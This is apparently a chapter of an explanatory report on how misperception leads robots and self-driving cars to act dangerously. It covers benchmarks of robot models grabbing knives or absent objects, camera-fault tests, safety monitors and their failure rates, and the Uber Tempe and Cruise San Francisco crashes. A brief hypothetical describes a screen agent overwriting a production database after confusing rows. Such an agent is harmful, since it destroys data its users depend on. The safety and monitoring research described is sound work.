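The detector is separate from the model that writes the notes, but both use the same camera images. If glare hid the button just as the gripper passed over it, the model could report a press that never happened, and the detector's evidence would appear to confirm it.

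## Robots that reach for the wrong object or one that is absent

In some robots, a language model writes a plan and separate software turns it into movements. Li and colleagues mention SayCan as an early example. In other robots, a vision-language-action model produces the movements directly, without a written plan. RT-2 did this in 2023 by treating movements as tokens, which the model produced the same way it produced words.

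The difference between planning and direct control affects which safety techniques can work. A plan that uses a dishwasher implies that there is one, and a person or a program can check this before the robot moves. A typical direct-control model outputs seven numbers at each step: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it. None of these numbers identifies an object, so a monitor has no reasoning to read and the user has no statement to confirm. These models also learn mostly by imitating demonstrations of completed tasks, which don't teach them to refuse.

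Some models predict a subtask before they produce movements. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, works this way. A monitor with access to the subtask might read "pick up the cheese" even if the gripper was closing on a knife.

### Planners that count on missing objects

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested whether planners notice that a household task does not fit the room. They gave 12 language models a task and a list of the objects in a simulated home, with the states each object could be in. The models had to write goals for the robot, such as having the clothes inside the washing machine. The researchers created 2,574 mismatched prompts by changing an existing benchmark in four ways:

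- They mentioned an absent object in the task without changing what the robot had to do.
- They removed an object that the task required.
- They replaced the names of objects in the list with synonyms.
- They replaced the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene.

The table shows the share of objects in the models' goals that were not on the list. These results come from VirtualHome, one of the study's two simulators.

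| Model | Original prompts | Absent object mentioned | Required object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 20.4% | 17.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

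Some of these hallucinations are fairly harmless. If an object is listed as "washer" and the model outputs "washing machine", the robot's software may fail to find a match, but the model has not invented an object. In another case, the task included a warning not to bump into a printer that was not there, and the model added a goal of not touching it. The unrelated scenes are more worrying because the models planned whole tasks around missing objects.

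The main experiment provides little evidence about vision, since the models received a correct list in text. Their written reasoning suggests they knew they were filling gaps, as Claude Opus 4.6 probably did with the missing email. One small model wrote that the washing machine "isn't listed, which is a problem", then assumed it was probably part of the scene. A monitor reading that reasoning could have caught the error.

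More reasoning did not always help. In the unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.5 Flash named absent objects at a rate of 36.0% with its thinking mode on and 18.4% with it off. There was no image, so the result cannot be explained by the model paying less attention to the image as it reasons, which is what earlier studies attributed similar results to.

A smaller experiment did include images. The researchers gave three open vision-language models tasks that mentioned absent objects, and counted how many of those objects appeared in the goals.

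| Model | Image only | Text list only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | 31.8% | 30.3% | 24.4% |
| Llama-11B-Vision | 46.9% | 41.5% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 33.0% | 24.1% |

Replacing the image with an accurate list lowered the rate by only 1.5 to 5.4 points, so poor vision probably did not cause most of these errors, at least for small models and this one type of mismatch.

A planner can also avoid hallucinating and still produce a bad plan. When a task called for a washing machine that was not there, one model turned on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and set a goal of picking up clothes instead. The right response was to produce no plan. In the unrelated scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined or left the plan empty in 73.7% of its answers without hallucinations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 66.4%. When only one required object was missing, the rates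 fell to 20.0% and 5.7%.

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two kinds of feedback on three smaller models. They either told the model that its answer was inconsistent with the scene or named the missing objects. In the unrelated scenes, Llama-3-8B mentioned 66% of the missing objects before feedback, 59% after the general feedback, and 25% after the specific feedback.

Specific feedback requires another component to detect what is missing. A program can do this easily if it has a correct list of the objects present, by comparing the names in the plan with those on the list. The program could also reject the plan outright, which would be safer than asking a model to revise it. In a real home, however, the list usually has to come from a camera and a recognition system, and either could be wrong.

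### Asking for help when a plan is uncertain

A robot could also ask a person when it is unsure. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their system handles this in four steps:

1. A language model writes several possible next actions, and the software adds an option for "none of these".
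2. The model assigns a probability to each option.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. The researchers first collect *N* example tasks with known correct answers. For each one, they calculate an error score:

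*score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option*

They then sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an error rate of *ε*, they choose the score at position *(N + 1)(1 − ε)*, rounded up. With 99 examples and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay in the set, so the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.8 and the metal bowl 0.1, the robot goes ahead with the plastic one.

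The method guarantees that the set will include the correct option in at least 90% of new tasks, if those tasks come from the same mix of situations as the examples. This holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poorly calibrated planner will ask more often.

But the guarantee covers only the choice between written options. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the planner's text describes the objects correctly. If the recognition system swaps the labels on the two bowls, the planner can correctly and confidently choose "put the plastic bowl in the microwave", and the robot will microwave the metal one. If the planner's set misses the right option in 10% of tasks and the recognition system mislabels a relevant object in 5%, up to 15% of tasks could go wrong.

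Developers could extend the guarantee to perception by calibrating the whole system on camera images and judging each example by which bowl the robot would pick up. The robot would then ask for help more often. The guarantee could still fail in a kitchen with different lighting, because the new images would not come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

Some of the same researchers later applied conformal prediction directly to vision. In *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), Dixit, Mei and colleagues enlarge the boxes that a robot's vision system draws around obstacles until the boxes are reliable enough to navigate by. Larger boxes help a robot avoid a chair, but they don't help it tell metal from plastic.

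### The knife on the cheese

In one simulated scene, a robot was told to pick up the cream cheese and place it in a basket. A knife lay on top of the cheese, and the robot put the knife in the basket. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the robot misidentifying the knife as its target.

To provoke failures, the researchers took tabletop tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, and placed one hazardous object where the robot's arm was likely to encounter it. If nothing went wrong, their software moved the object closer to the arm's path and tried again, up to ten times. There was always a safe way for the robot to complete the task.

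In 32 of the scenes, the hazard was picking up a knife, and the six models tested did so in 88.8% to 95.0% of attempts. These rates measure how easily someone can provoke this failure, but not how often it would happen in an ordinary kitchen.

π0.5 probably didn't pick up the knife mainly because it mistook it for the cheese. It picked up the knife in 95.0% of attempts and completed the task in 80.6%, so it must have done both in at least 75.6%. A robot that mistook the knife for the cheese would normally leave the cheese behind and fail. In most attempts, π0.5 may have gripped the knife and the cheese together or picked up the cheese afterwards.

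The models also seem to have detected the knife. Zhang and colleagues mapped the attention of π0 and π0.5 in several scenes. It covered the knife almost the whole time, but in a scene where the arm knocked over a wine bottle, it rarely covered the bottle. The researchers caution that attention does not establish what caused an action.

Another possibility is that the arm follows a familiar path and grips whatever is there. π0 completed 94.2% of the ordinary tasks with the normal instructions and 47.1% when the instruction was blank, so it had evidently learned to infer the task from the scene. Zhang and colleagues also found that hazards in random positions caused fewer failures. This fits the explanation, although a knife far from the arm would be easier to avoid whatever the cause of the failures.

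A useful test would be to move the knife from on top of the cheese to beside it. If the robot still reached for the knife, it would probably be confusing the two objects. If it took the cheese, the knife's original position probably caused the earlier mistake. A planner might have named its target, but when a model controls the robot directly, researchers have to infer what went wrong from experiments like this.

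The problem also occurred on real robots. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 and π0.5 on Franka arms, which completed three ordinary tasks more than 90% of the time. In some trials they then put a knife on the cup or pear that the robot had to pick up, and in others they placed cups in the arm's path. They report unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials for both kinds of hazard, though the exact rate is uncertain because they ran only ten trials per task.

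More capable models behaved unsafely more often in the simulated tests. OpenVLA completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of attempts with hazards. Its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. A less capable robot may fail before it reaches a dangerous object such as a knife, much as some chat models gave harmless answers because they did not understand a dangerous picture.

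When a model produces no written reasoning, a monitor can check its internal activity instead. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to recognise signs of danger in π0's internal activity and stop the arm. On tasks like those in its training, the network cut unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two unfamiliar tasks, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, but success on ordinary tasks also dropped by ten points. The network is a promising additional safeguard, but it misses too much unsafe behaviour to be the only one.

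### Picking up a look-alike

A robot can grasp an object safely but choose the wrong one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, trained eight vision-language-action models on 19,664 collision-free simulated demonstrations, then tested them around obstacles, moving objects and human hands. The failures included stable grasps of the wrong object, without collisions, particularly in scenes with several similar objects. One instruction asked for the black bowl next to the cookie box, so the robot had to identify the right bowl by its position.

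This resembles misbinding, but the robot may instead have ignored part of the instruction or repeated a movement from training. The models' outputs do not show which bowl they identified as the one beside the box.

Cui and colleagues describe these grasps qualitatively, but their other results put an upper limit on how common the grasps could be. On the basic tabletop tasks, π0.5 succeeded 58.0% of the time and collided with something 2.7% of the time. The remaining 39.3% of runs include wrong grasps and runs in which the arm hesitated, got stuck or ran out of time.

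Grasping the wrong object lowers a robot's success rate but does not count as a collision. A robot choosing between two bottles of medicine could therefore deliver the wrong one without any recorded collisions. To detect this error, a benchmark would have to record which object the robot picked up.

*LIBERO-Safety* tested refusal on two reasoning models that were separate from the models controlling the arm. Cui and colleagues gave each one a picture and an instruction and asked whether the action was safe. RoboBrain2.0-7B refused 80% of the openly malicious instructions but only 20% of those with subtle traps. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56% and 36%, respectively. A robot could use such a model to screen requests, but that would not stop the arm from reaching for the wrong object.

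### Black images and frozen images

Direct-control models also keep moving when a camera fails. A chat model that receives no picture may invent a description, but a reader can at least question it. *BLACKOUT VS. FREEZE* (Suh, Han and colleagues, September 2026) compared two camera faults in robots, one where the image turns black and one where it freezes while the robot keeps moving.

They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T in simulation. Each robot had one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist, and only one camera failed at a time. The table shows results for π0.5 over 150 attempts per condition, with the fault present from the start. In these runs, the model also received readings of the arm's position (proprioception).

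| Camera condition | Task completed | Another object moved by over 2 cm | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

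Frozen images were much more dangerous than black ones, probably because a frozen image looks like valid evidence. If it shows the gripper short of a bowl, the model may keep pushing the gripper forward after it has reached the bowl. With a frozen wrist camera, the robot's movements were almost the same as normal for the first 20 steps, but bore little or no resemblance to them after 50. Black images tended to make the robot move less.

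Black images could be worse once the robot was holding something. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts with proprioception and 28.7% without it. For GR00T, the rates were 6.7% and 42.7%. Proprioception gives a robot the position of its hand, but it did not compensate for losing sight of the object. When the researchers erased only the objects from the wrist camera's view, neither model succeeded in more than 2.7% of attempts, even though the other camera still showed the objects.

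Suh and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm, which had to put a block in a bowl. In ten trials per condition, it succeeded ten times with both cameras working, nine with the scene camera black, five with the scene camera frozen, and never with the wrist camera black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. The wrist camera was important, as it had been in simulation, but frozen images did not consistently cause the extreme joint positions seen in simulation.

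Blacking out a camera in 20% of the training examples raised success with a frozen scene camera from 2.7% to 53.0%. Another remedy replaced the faulty image inside the model with an average of normal ones. With a black scene camera, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7%, but it also raised the share of attempts that disturbed other objects from 6.7% to 13.3%.

Software outside the model could detect both a black image and a frozen one. A black image is easy to recognize, and a frozen feed repeats exactly the same image, which a working camera rarely does because of sensor noise. The robot could then slow down or stop. Stopping is usually safer than acting on an old image, though it could be a problem if the robot is pouring boiling water.

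### When success is unsafe

Luo and colleagues use the term "unsafe success" for cases where a robot completes its task but does something dangerous along the way or leaves a hazard behind. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot simply moves the can, the bottle falls. An ordinary benchmark still records a success, because it only checks whether the can ends up on the plate.

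The SafeStage benchmark has 97 tasks. In some, the robot must deal with a hazard before moving its target, as with the bottle on the can. In others, it must avoid something on the way or leave objects in a stable position. The simulator records safety violations separately from the task's result, and keeps monitoring for five seconds after the task is complete in case something rolls away or falls.

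Luo and colleagues tested four models: π0.5, GR00T, DreamZero and Cosmos3. With ordinary instructions, the robots completed the task in 33.7% of attempts and did so safely in 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe. The researchers chose tasks in which the most direct method was dangerous, so the unsafe share would presumably be lower in everyday use.

Telling the robot to be careful barely helped. When the prompt included a general reminder to work safely, 70.0% of successes were still unsafe. When a prompt described the specific hazard, for example that the bottle was resting on the can and had to be moved first, overall success fell to 22.0% and safe success to 5.9%. That means 73.2% of the successes were unsafe.

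The specific prompt told the robots that the bottle was on the can, which should have helped if they had only failed to see it. But on tasks with a hazard at the start, the violation rate hardly changed, falling from 91.8% to 90.8%. The robots may have been unable to follow the longer instructions, or they may not have known how to move the bottle first. The result doesn't rule out misperception, but it suggests that seeing the scene correctly would not be enough to prevent violations.

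### Backing up before an accident

*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a separate system that tries to predict accidents and move the arm back before they happen. It leaves the original vision-language-action model unchanged.

A second vision-language model receives recent camera images, the arm's position and the next proposed movement. It estimates how likely a hazard is and how soon it might happen, with separate estimates for problems with the arm, such as a collision, and with objects, such as dropping a cup. About once a second, a small controller uses these estimates to choose whether to carry on, save the current arm position as a safe point, or return to an earlier safe point. After a return, the original model tries again. Many models like it choose movements partly at random, so the second attempt may avoid the problem.

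In simulation, Lou and colleagues ran 384 attempts per method across 24 tasks. SafeLoop reduced the number of attempts with hazards by about 70%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share of attempts with arm-related hazards fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while task success stayed at about 68%. The researchers also tested the system on three real-robot tasks, with 25 attempts at each.

The system depends on the next attempt being different from the last. Suppose a robot heads for a collision in 30% of its attempts, and the system always notices in time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of three such attempts in a row is only 2.7%. If the robot heads for a collision in 90% of its attempts, for example because it keeps misjudging where a glass is, the chance rises to 73%. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that does not vary may repeat.

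Returning the arm to an earlier position also does not undo changes to the rest of the scene, such as a spilled drink or a broken glass. The prediction therefore has to come before the damage occurs. Because the predictor also relies on camera images, it may miss the same things the robot does.

A wrong grasp might not trigger SafeLoop, which looks for hazards such as collisions, falling objects and an arm that is stuck or out of control. A robot that picks up the wrong bottle of medicine, carries it steadily and puts it down gently causes none of these. To catch that mistake, something other than the robot's own cameras, such as a barcode scanner or a radio tag on the label, would have to identify the bottle.

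## Two self-driving car accidents in which the scene was misread

The robot arms in these experiments did most of their damage in simulation, but self-driving cars have injured people on public roads. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise struck a woman and then dragged her about 20 feet. Investigators had the data from both cars and found that each car's software had a false record of the person in front of it.

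Both cars used separate programs to detect objects, track them, predict their paths and choose the car's movements. The programs used data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Neither car used a vision-language model, interpreted written instructions or had refusal training, so the accidents cannot show how a language model would behave in traffic. But because the programs were separate, investigators could work out where an error about the scene arose and how it led to an action, which is hard to do with a single large model.

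### Six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the Tempe crash from the car's data. At 9:58 p.m., the car, a modified Volvo, was in the right lane, and the woman was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk.

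| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
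| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected the woman from about 350 feet away and kept detecting something there until it hit her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car slowed slightly just before the impact, but it had begun slowing to prepare for a right turn at the next junction.

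### One person recorded as a series of new objects

To predict where something is going, software needs at least two positions that belong to the same object:

*speed = (later position − earlier position) / time between them*

Calculating a person's speed from their position takes at least two measurements. If a person is 24 feet to the side of a car's lane and half a second later is 22 feet away, they are approaching the lane at 4 feet per second. At that speed, they will reach it in another 5.5 seconds.

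Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it changed the woman's classification from "vehicle" to "other" or "bicycle", it had only her current position to work from, and it usually predicted that she would stay there.

Uber's software had a binding failure across time. It had measured the woman's earlier positions but did not keep them linked to her. The vision-language models in the binding experiments had a similar failure when they attached a colour to the wrong object.

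The lost history explains only some of the wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software did have some history and still predicted that she would move along the next lane. It assigned each object a likely goal based on its classification, and the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a lane was to follow that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it had to use their movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. While the software misclassified her, even a complete record of her positions might not have been enough to predict that she would cross.

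Uber later changed both parts of the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and treated crossing the road away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

The changing labels could also have served as a warning. The software had changed the object's classification twice by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet from the point of collision. Braking at about 3 metres per second squared, less than half of the software's limit, would have stopped the car in time. A rule to slow down for any object near the road whose label keeps changing could have triggered this braking without identifying the object. The rule would also have slowed the car for many harmless objects, and Uber was already worried about false alarms.

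### A second without braking

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, did not brake for the next second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It gave the software time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over, and was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

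After the pause, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph under this limit, and to about 23 mph under the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards.

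The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the true results might have been worse, but the simulation is still good evidence that an external check can help, since the Volvo system would not have used the false record in Uber's software.

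### The person who was supposed to notice

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, not the misclassification. She was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. In a reconstruction on the same road at night, a police officer could see a stand-in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

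Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on the operator's attention to make up for it. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system that usually works. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017, and it said it seldom checked the videos of its operators. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight and weak safety culture as contributing causes.

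Watch mode for screen agents could fail in the same way, because it also depends on a person paying attention to long stretches of uneventful work. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car and limited its speed to 25 mph.

### A side impact that was really a frontal one

In the San Francisco accident, the serious misreading came after the first impact. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. A human-driven Nissan hit a woman in the lane next to the Cruise car and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Until then, the Cruise car had correctly classified and tracked both her and the Nissan.

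She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. According to Exponent, that was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The car began to brake 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

After the collision, the software's next action depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which it worked out from the object's tracked position just before the impact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for this purpose detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact.

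The car pulled over to get out of traffic, which was its response to a side impact and milder than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

Another error, in the car's map, made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but the map labelled the edge of that lane incorrectly, so the software determined that the car still had to move.

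The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then moved forward again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged the woman about 20 feet. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

The car finally stopped dragging the person because its left rear wheel had not been turning at the same speed as the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault and ordered an immediate stop, although nobody had designed this check to detect a person under the car.

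To avoid the second movement, Cruise's software had to locate the woman. Recognising her as a person would not have prevented it, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, a sensible precaution against misclassification. Exponent therefore ruled out the unstable classification as a cause of the dragging.

### When a safety rule does the harm

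Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. In San Francisco, the car misread the scene and followed this rule, dragging the pedestrian as it pulled over. Uber's one-second pause was also a safety rule. It was meant to prevent sudden braking for no reason, which is dangerous, but it also delayed the car's response to a real person.

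A small calculation shows how certain a car should be before it moves. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under or against the car. Let *H* be the harm done by moving if someone is there, and *h* the harm done by staying in traffic if nobody is. Moving is the better choice only if:

*p × H < (1 − p) × h*

If *H* is 1,000 times as large as *h*, then *p* has to be below about 0.1%, so the car should move only if it is more than 99.9% sure that nobody is there. A rule that treats the most likely type of impact as certain will move the car far too readily.

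Always staying put would not be safe either. On a railway crossing, *h* could be nearly as large as *H*, and moving could be right even with a substantial chance that someone was there. The best fallback depends on the scene, so a perception error can affect the fallback as well as the original action.

Screen agents could have the same problem. An agent that notices it has made a mistake in a staging database might restore an old backup. If it has confused the staging and production rows in the console, it could overwrite the production database, which would do more damage than the original mistake.

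### What the Cruise recall changed

Cruise recalled its collision-detection software. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the defect could appear when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. The recall covered 950 units, and Cruise estimated that all had the defect. Cruise reported that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was in the October accident. The filing does not mention the map.

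Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defect could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company's cars had driven just over five million miles before the accident. A fleet would have a 61% chance of covering five million miles without such a collision at the higher rate, and a 95% chance at the lower rate, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the defect before the accident. Cruise produced its estimate by reviewing past driving data and running simulations of similar situations. It could have done this before the accident if it had thought to look.

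### Would better values have helped?

None of these repairs changed the cars' goals. Uber's software already planned its route around obstacles, and giving more weight to avoiding pedestrians would not have helped while its record of the scene contained no pedestrian. Cruise's software was already cautious about anything that might be a person.

One could reasonably object that values also determine how much risk a system accepts when it is unsure. Uber accepted late braking to reduce false alarms, and a more cautious designer, or a model trained to be more cautious, might have chosen differently. In Tempe, more caution could have saved the woman's life if the software had treated the changing labels as a sign of uncertainty. It would have helped much less in San Francisco if the software recorded the side impact with no sign of uncertainty. Training a model to be careful can help with perception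 errors only if its perception system also outputs a measure of uncertainty.

More sensors would not obviously have helped either. Uber's car had a lidar unit, eight radars and 11 cameras, and a camera on the Cruise car recorded the woman's legs, but the software did not use the available information correctly. Redundancy is more useful when a second component can detect a problem independently and stop the car. The Volvo's braking system might have done this, and the comparison of wheel speeds eventually did.

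The repairs also differ in how widely they apply. Keeping object histories fixes one specific fault. A changed fallback rule can limit the damage from several kinds of misreading, including unforeseen ones. Human supervision could in principle catch any error, but the Tempe operator shows how unreliable it can be. A software recall is valuable because a defect in shared software affects every car, and the recall can reach them all at once.

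### How far to trust the investigations

Accident investigations, unlike benchmarks, record in detail how a misreading led to a real injury. They do not show how often this happens, because investigators choose cases that have already gone badly wrong.

The Tempe report is the stronger source because the NTSB is independent and its investigators checked the car's data against records from Volvo's own systems. But some of its evidence on the repairs comes from Uber, which ran a simulation and found that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The simulation tested the software on the accident that prompted the repairs, so it is weak evidence about other accidents.

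Cruise hired the firms that investigated the San Francisco accident, and Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre, points out that the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and that the firm is known for working with defendants. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes the defect by quoting Cruise's recall filing. The main findings are still probably reliable, because several are unfavourable to Cruise. For example, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

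Regulators almost missed the most important part of the accident, which was that the car moved again and dragged the woman. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit, complaining that the company had not disclosed this. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video of it without explaining it, and in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead the officials, but it did not interview them. Like Cruise, a developer investigating its own AI agent would control most of the evidence.

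Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and then drove on too early. It attributes this to a change in how the software predicted other vehicles' behaviour, combined with a rule against holding up buses. Official documents on Waymo's school bus problems do not list perception as a cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair.

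In one incident in Austin in January 2026, the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the school bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months; the Tempe report took 20. Developers of AI agents often replace their models within a few months, so by the time an equally thorough investigation of an agent was finished, few people might still use the model.
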